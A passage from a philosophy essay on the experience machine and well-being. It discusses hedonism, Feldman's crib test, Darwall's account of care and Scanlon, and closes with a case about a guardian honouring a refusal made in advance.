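Hawkins, who is not a hedonist, finds it strange to say that the mother benefits from a success she never hears about. When someone runs a marathon and knows it, the marathon itself seems valuable to Hawkins, and the knowledge matters because it gives the runner access to that value. This makes the view in the last column attractive, though Hawkins remains undecided about it.

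Its drawback is that it gives people a reason to avoid bad news. The businessman's wife could say that her affair harms him only if somebody tells him. Hawkins suggests that the problem largely disappears if knowledge of one's own life is also good in itself, because bad news would then be good for him in one way and bad in another. She supports the value of such knowledge with a case that involves no lying and no machine. If she developed dementia and forgot her children, it seems her life would be worse, even if she didn't know she had forgotten them and felt no regret.

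All three views rank Molly above Polly, so we can't use the judgement about the twins to choose between them, or to support desire theory in particular, as philosophers often do with the machine. The views differ on how badly off Polly is. If unfulfilled desires are bad for her even when she doesn't know they are unfulfilled, a great deal goes wrong in her life. On the other two views, her life is worse mainly because it lacks certain goods, and a century of pleasure might still leave her quite well off.

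In his blog post *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp imagines a machine that creates one virtual world for everyone connected to it, much like the connected tanks, so that people inside have friends and make their own decisions. Climbing the virtual Kilimanjaro takes as much planning and skill as climbing the real one. Crisp doubts it would matter to the climbers' well-being that the mountain isn't real, and he calls the experience machine a distraction.

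But Crisp's machine doesn't help a hedonist answer the case of Polly. If people in the shared world are better off than she is, although her life is as pleasant as theirs, then something besides pleasure is good for them. Crisp accepts this and says that hedonism's fault, if it has one, is that it leaves out other values. He objects that nobody needs a machine to show this, since we can compare two people who enjoy themselves equally, only one of whom knows a great deal. A critic of hedonism can accept that and still use Molly and Polly, as long as she claims only that Polly is missing something, not that the missing thing is reality itself.

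### Differences where there seem to be none

Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau (2016) argue that the comparison of lives fails because critics who think reality matters for how well a life goes have to find differences in well-being where there are none. They distinguish between two desires people might have, one to contribute to reality and the other to experience it accurately.

In some cases, neither contributing something to the world nor being right about it seems to make a person better off. Two women each post a cheque to a flood relief fund and never think about it again. One cheque arrives, but the other slips behind a sorting machine and stays there. Only the first woman has contributed something, but it sounds strange to say that she is better off. Similarly, two people might admire stars that look exactly alike, when one of the stars burned out a thousand years ago. Only the person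 looking at the other star is right about what is in the sky, but neither person seems better off than the other.

A critic could insist that each case contains a difference too small to notice. This is possible, but she would be asking people to distrust their judgement about the stars while relying on their judgement about Molly and Polly.

She has a better reply if only some facts count. Hawkins thinks it is good for a person to know the significant facts of her own life, such as the main things she has done and how the important people in it feel about her. She also needs to remember a good many lesser events, but it doesn't much matter which ones. Hawkins can't say what she did on most days of any given year and doubts that she would be much better off if she could. On this view, a mistake about one star doesn't make a person worse off, but Polly lacks something good for her because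 she is mistaken about everything she has done and everyone she believes she has loved.

Forcehimes and Semrau could ask how a large number of mistakes can be bad for someone if each one is harmless. But other goods work the same way. A friendship can survive one insincere compliment, but it is hardly a friendship if every compliment is insincere. The critic still needs some account of when harmless mistakes together become bad for someone, and Hawkins admits that hers is imprecise.

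The lost cheque is a harder case, because giving money to flood victims looks like a significant act. A critic can deny that contributing to the world is good for the contributor and rely only on knowledge and relationships, as Hawkins's view allows. But this would concede something to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, since part of the reason P's life looks so much better than Q's would have nothing to do with P's own good.

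Forcehimes and Semrau, like Lin, argue from how well off two people seem when everything feels the same to them. Lin's pair, Molly and Polly, seem to differ in well-being, while the two stargazers seem equally well off. A hedonist who trusts the judgement about the stargazers therefore needs a specific reason to distrust the one about Molly and Polly.

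## Choosing for someone else

Readers who compare Molly's life with Polly's may feel nothing for either woman and judge the two lives as they would judge characters in a novel. Readers who loved Polly would want things to go well for her, and their wishes for her might show what they think is good for her. Their own duties would also matter less than when they decide whether to plug into the machine themselves, because the life isn't theirs. Several philosophers have used this link between caring about someone and wanting what is good for her to explain what well-being is.

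### The crib test

In Feldman's crib test, a loving mother looks at her newborn son in his crib and hopes that his life will turn out well for him. Feldman suggested that well-being is the kind of value she has in mind.

A newborn is a good test case because he has made no promises, has no patients or dependants, and holds no views about what is worthy of a human being. He also has no wish to stay in touch with reality, so a parent who wants him to have a real life isn't deferring to his preferences.

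To apply the test to the machine, suppose that the mother will die before her son grows up. In one future, a kind family adopts him. In the other, an accident kills everyone else in the house, and the friendly beings from another galaxy can keep him alive only in a tank, where he has exactly the experiences he would have had with the family. She can hope for one future or the other but can't influence which comes about.

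Most parents would probably hope for the adoptive family rather than the machine. The mother can't be hoping for it because she wants her son's company, since she will be dead, and nobody treats him badly in either future. It matters that she is hoping and not choosing, because a mother who had to choose might think the machine would be good for her son and still believe she had no right to put him there before he was old enough to decide.

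The freebie problem applies here too, because the two futures are equally pleasant and she might prefer the real one just in case. We could instead ask her to imagine that the adoptive family is cold and that her son will be lonely for most of his childhood. Some mothers would then hope for the tank, much as many of Weijers's respondents chose the machine for the stranger Boris. Those mothers could still think that a boy in the tank misses something.

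### What else a loving parent hopes for

Parents hope that their children will be decent and make something of their lives, as well as be well off, and Feldman came to think that this ruins the test. He imagined an emissary who offers to grant a mother's prayer for her child but needs to know what she was praying for. The boy can have a life high in well-being but be somewhat immoral, or he can be perfectly virtuous but have less well-being. Feldman thought that a loving mother might say she had been praying for the virtuous life.

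The emissary could similarly ask the dying mother whether she hopes her son stays out of the tank because he would be worse off there or because she wants him to do something with his life. She may never have separated these two reasons.

The obvious remedy is to tell her to consider only what she wants *for the child's own sake*. This excludes some hopes, such as a father's wish that his son become a dictator to live out the father's fantasies, or a mother's hope that her daughter will cure malaria, if the mother is thinking only of the patients.

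The phrase "for his own sake" is less effective against the hope that a child will be kind. Most parents who want a kind son want it partly because they love him, and would want it even if the neighbours never benefited. Some of them think that kind people lead better lives, so their hope is about his well-being. Others think that loving someone includes wanting him to be good, whether or not he gains by it. Both groups would truthfully say they want him to be kind for his own sake, so the phrase doesn't separate them. The same is true of a parent who wants her son to use his talents.

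Another way to separate hopes about someone's well-being from other hopes for them is to ask whom people feel sorry for. Hooker compares two people, Upright and Unscrupulous, whose lives are equally full of pleasure, knowledge, friendship and other goods. The only difference is that Upright is morally good. Hooker thinks people don't feel sorry for Unscrupulous, and he takes this as a sign that moral virtue isn't part of well-being. Similarly, if a mother would be ashamed of a son who became a prosperous crook but wouldn't feel sorry for him, her hope that he will be honest probably isn't a hope about his well-being.

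She might then feel sorry for a son who spends a blissful life in the tank, as some readers pity Polly. A hedonist couldn't explain her pity by saying that parents want their children to be admirable. But if she doesn't feel sorry for him, little follows. A man might have no friends but be content in every other way, with good food, a beautiful garden and a house by the sea. Many people who think friendship is good for a person would not feel sorry for him, because the rest of his life is so pleasant. The son in the tank is happier still, so even parents who think he lacks something important might not pity him.

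People's sympathies also depend on their values. Someone who cares deeply about virtue may feel sorry for Unscrupulous, and an ascetic may feel no sympathy for a person who never has pleasure.

### Wanting something for a person out of care

In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) argues that something is good for a person if one ought to want it for her insofar as one cares for her. Because the test is what one ought to want, the father's dream of raising a dictator doesn't by itself make that life good for his child. The person who cares may also be the woman herself, since people can care about themselves.

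Darwall distinguishes caring about someone from simply wanting them to do well. Care is directed at the person, and the wish for their good comes from it. A gambler who has bet on a boxer's recovery wants him to recover and will be disappointed if he doesn't, but someone who cares about the boxer will be sad for him.

Darwall also separates a person's good from what she values, as the hedonist's reply to the machine requires. For example, he tries to provide things for his children that will bear fruit, if at all, decades after his death, when he can no longer benefit much from anything. Someone who cared about a woman who refused the machine might wish she cared less about living in the real world.

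Darwall distinguishes empathy from sympathy. To empathise with someone is to imagine her situation as it seems to her, and to sympathise is to view it as somebody who cares about her would. People who empathise with a severely depressed woman imagine how worthless she feels, but when they sympathise with her, they see her and her welfare as important. In the tank the contrast is reversed, because everything seems splendid to the woman inside, while a friend who sympathises with her also knows that she is alone. The friend can therefore be sad for her even though the woman isn't sad. A hedonist will say that the friend's sadness is a mistake, because nothing the friend knows makes the woman's life any less pleasant.

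Darwall doesn't claim that his definition settles such disputes. He imagines a novelist who happily believes that her book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two of her friends might agree about everything else and still disagree about whether this pleasant illusion is good for her, other things being equal. In his view, they disagree about whether people who care for her should want her to have it. The machine extends this kind of illusion to a whole life, and the friends could disagree about it in the same way.

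To answer the question about the machine, we need a view about what it makes sense to want for people we love. Darwall's view is that much of what benefits people comes from activities in which they realise and appreciate things of value. In *Beyond Price*, Velleman takes up the Aristotelian thought that what it makes sense to want for a person out of love is that she fully express her capacities. The woman in the tank would be missing a great deal on either view. But a hedonist who loves her daughter can say that she wants a happy life for her when she thinks only of her daughter, and it would be unfair to accuse her of not really caring.

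### Whether care leaves out the other hopes

On Darwall's definition, if parents ought to want their son to be decent, and to want it because they care for him, then being decent is good for him. Their wish therefore doesn't need to be filtered out when judging his well-being. In Feldman's contrary example, a mother loves her son and prays that he will be virtuous, but accepts that virtue will make him worse off.

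The disagreement depends on what "out of care" means. If it means "with a view to his well-being", the mother can apply the test only if she already knows which of her hopes are about his well-being. If it means a feeling people can recognise without a definition, her hope that he will be virtuous passes the test, because it comes from love.

Darwall chooses the feeling. He thinks that care is a natural psychological state, and that people know how to use it in explanations. We say that a man wants his friend to do well because he cares about her, but never that he cares about her because he wants her to do well. Darwall also considers the objection that care seems to be a response to what is good for a person, so what is good for her must be settled first. He answers that well-being is an idea about what one ought to want, since the novelist's friends agree on all the other facts and still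 disagree. That answer is reasonable, but it doesn't help Feldman's mother sort out her hopes.

The phrase "for the child's own sake" rules out the parent's own interests, other people's interests, and most duties as reasons for the choice, but it doesn't reliably rule out moral and perfectionist hopes.

People love an old dog without hoping that it will be accomplished. Suppose that a dog's owner must go into hospital for the rest of his life, and that a machine could let the dog believe he was still at home. If the owner gladly accepted, a hedonist could say that, ideals aside, people want only pleasant experience for those they love. A critic could answer that a dog has less to lose than a person. If the owner hesitated because his dog would be greeting someone who wasn't there, ideals about a worthy life couldn't explain his hesitation. The surveys on the machine included only questions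 about people, so nobody knows how dog owners would answer.

### When the person has already refused

Suppose the hedonist is right that life in the machine would be better for nearly everyone, and that people refuse for reasons unrelated to their own good. Then anyone responsible for promoting another person's well-being, such as a parent or guardian, seems to have a reason to plug that person in against their will. A critic may find this absurd and blame hedonism for it.

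But hedonism only describes what is good for the woman. How other people should act depends on what they are obliged to do given her refusal, and philosophers have reasons to think that neither strong preferences nor well-being necessarily determines this.

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, asks how to compare people's claims to help from others. One could use a subjective standard, which goes by how strongly they want things, or an objective one, which doesn't rest on their preferences alone. His example is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon says it doesn't follow that the man has as strong a claim to help with the monument as to help in getting enough to eat. Most people agree. Scanlon admits, though, that the reasons for using an objective standard seem inconclusive and may be circular.

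A woman who refuses the machine because she finds a life of illusion contemptible resembles the man with the monument. Her ideal may matter more to her than any comfort. But if she needs very expensive help to live by it, the strength of her feeling doesn't by itself oblige others to pay.

The comparison doesn't show that they may plug her in. The man wants other people's labour and money, whereas she wants them to leave her alone. Although his claim to stone and workmen is weak, others may not force meals on him or pull down what he has built at his own expense.

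In *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) doubts that people close to us should always aim at our well-being. Suppose someone has good reason to become an artist or a labour organiser, although it will leave her worse off overall, and she can't do it without help from friends or family. Scanlon thinks they may have reason to help her. Whether they have reason to may depend on whether they are her friends, her lover or her parents, and a clearer idea of well-being wouldn't settle the question.

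In a note, Scanlon cites Darwall's earlier paper *Self-Interest and Self-Concern* (1997), which considers a similar case and suggests that concern for a person for her own sake may be in tension with "respect and concern for her as an autonomous agent". Caring for the would-be artist means wanting what is good for her, while respecting her means recognising that she is entitled to run her own life, even in ways that are somewhat bad for her. Someone who cared about the woman who refuses the machine might wish that she would go in, but if he also respected her, he would not put her there.

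If it would be wrong to plug in a woman who has refused, the reason may be that the decision is hers. People horrified by the thought of forcing her into a tank may therefore still think that she would be better off there. The crib test avoids this problem because the newborn has refused nothing, although a mother choosing for him has to consider the decisions he might one day want to make.

Respect is harder to apply when a person refuses because she thinks too little of herself. Darwall describes people who, out of depression or self-loathing, admit that something would be good for them but see no reason to pursue it. A man who loathes himself may even treat the benefit as a reason against it. He could refuse the machine because he would be happy inside, and his reason would be as non-prudential as the carpenter's. Darwall thinks this man is mistaken but not incoherent. On Darwall's theory,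 a person's good gives others reasons because the person is worth caring about, and the man remains worth caring about whatever he thinks of himself. Darwall's *Reply to Griffin, Raz, and Wolf* (2006) returns to whether well-being gives reasons to everyone or only to the person concerned, which suggests that this part of the theory was contested.

### Irene and her brother

Irene learns that a disease will gradually destroy her memory and judgement. Her doctors can offer her a place in a reliable machine when that happens. While still competent, she signs a refusal. She writes that life in the machine would probably be better for her than life in a nursing home, but that she has always insisted on knowing how things really are and doesn't want to end her life in a fiction. She appoints her brother as her guardian. Four years later she has forgotten the document and the ideal behind it. She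 is frightened most evenings, and the machine would take the fear away.

If Irene's brother asks only what he wants for her out of care, he will probably want the machine, and he needn't be a hedonist to do so. Even if he believes, like Hawkins, that it is good for people to know the significant facts of their own lives, Irene no longer knows most of them, so she has little of that knowledge left to lose. Her refusal also gives him no evidence that the machine would be bad for her, since she said it would probably be better.

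He still has a strong reason not to plug her in. She understood the choice, it concerned her own life, and while she was competent nobody could have overruled her for her own good. If he overruled her now, her decision would have counted only while she could defend it herself. She also appointed him knowing what she had written, and he accepted the role.

The case against him is that the frightened woman in the nursing home gets nothing from an ideal she no longer remembers. Perhaps Irene had authority over her own future but less over someone who has changed as much as she has. She may also have failed to foresee the fear. Her brother would know she had considered it if she had written that she wanted to stay out even if she was frightened every evening. But if she expected only to be forgetful, he could reasonably doubt that her refusal covers what has happened.

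Her reasons make a difference too.

| Why Irene refused | What her brother can infer about her good | How far the refusal binds him |
|---|---|---|
| She thought she would be worse off inside | Some evidence that she would be, since she knew herself well | Strongly, and her judgement also affects what care recommends |
| She thought she would be better off inside but did not want to live in a fiction | No evidence against the machine | Strongly, but only out of respect |
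| She thought she did not deserve to be happy | No evidence against the machine | Less, if she was depressed when she decided |
| She thought the machine would break down | Evidence only about the risk | Less, once he knows that the machine is safe |

A hedonist and a critic of hedonism could both accept all four rows. They would disagree about whether Irene, in the top row, made a mistake about her own good. The hedonist thinks she did, but neither thinks her brother may ignore a competent person's decision because it was mistaken.

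If he keeps her out of the machine, he still has to deal with her fear. Irene still has a claim to medicine, company and a light left on at night, just as the man who would give up a decent diet for his monument still has a claim to food. Her claims are as urgent as any other frightened patient's. But her ideal doesn't entitle her to a private nurse around the clock if paying for one would force the home to leave other patients without care.
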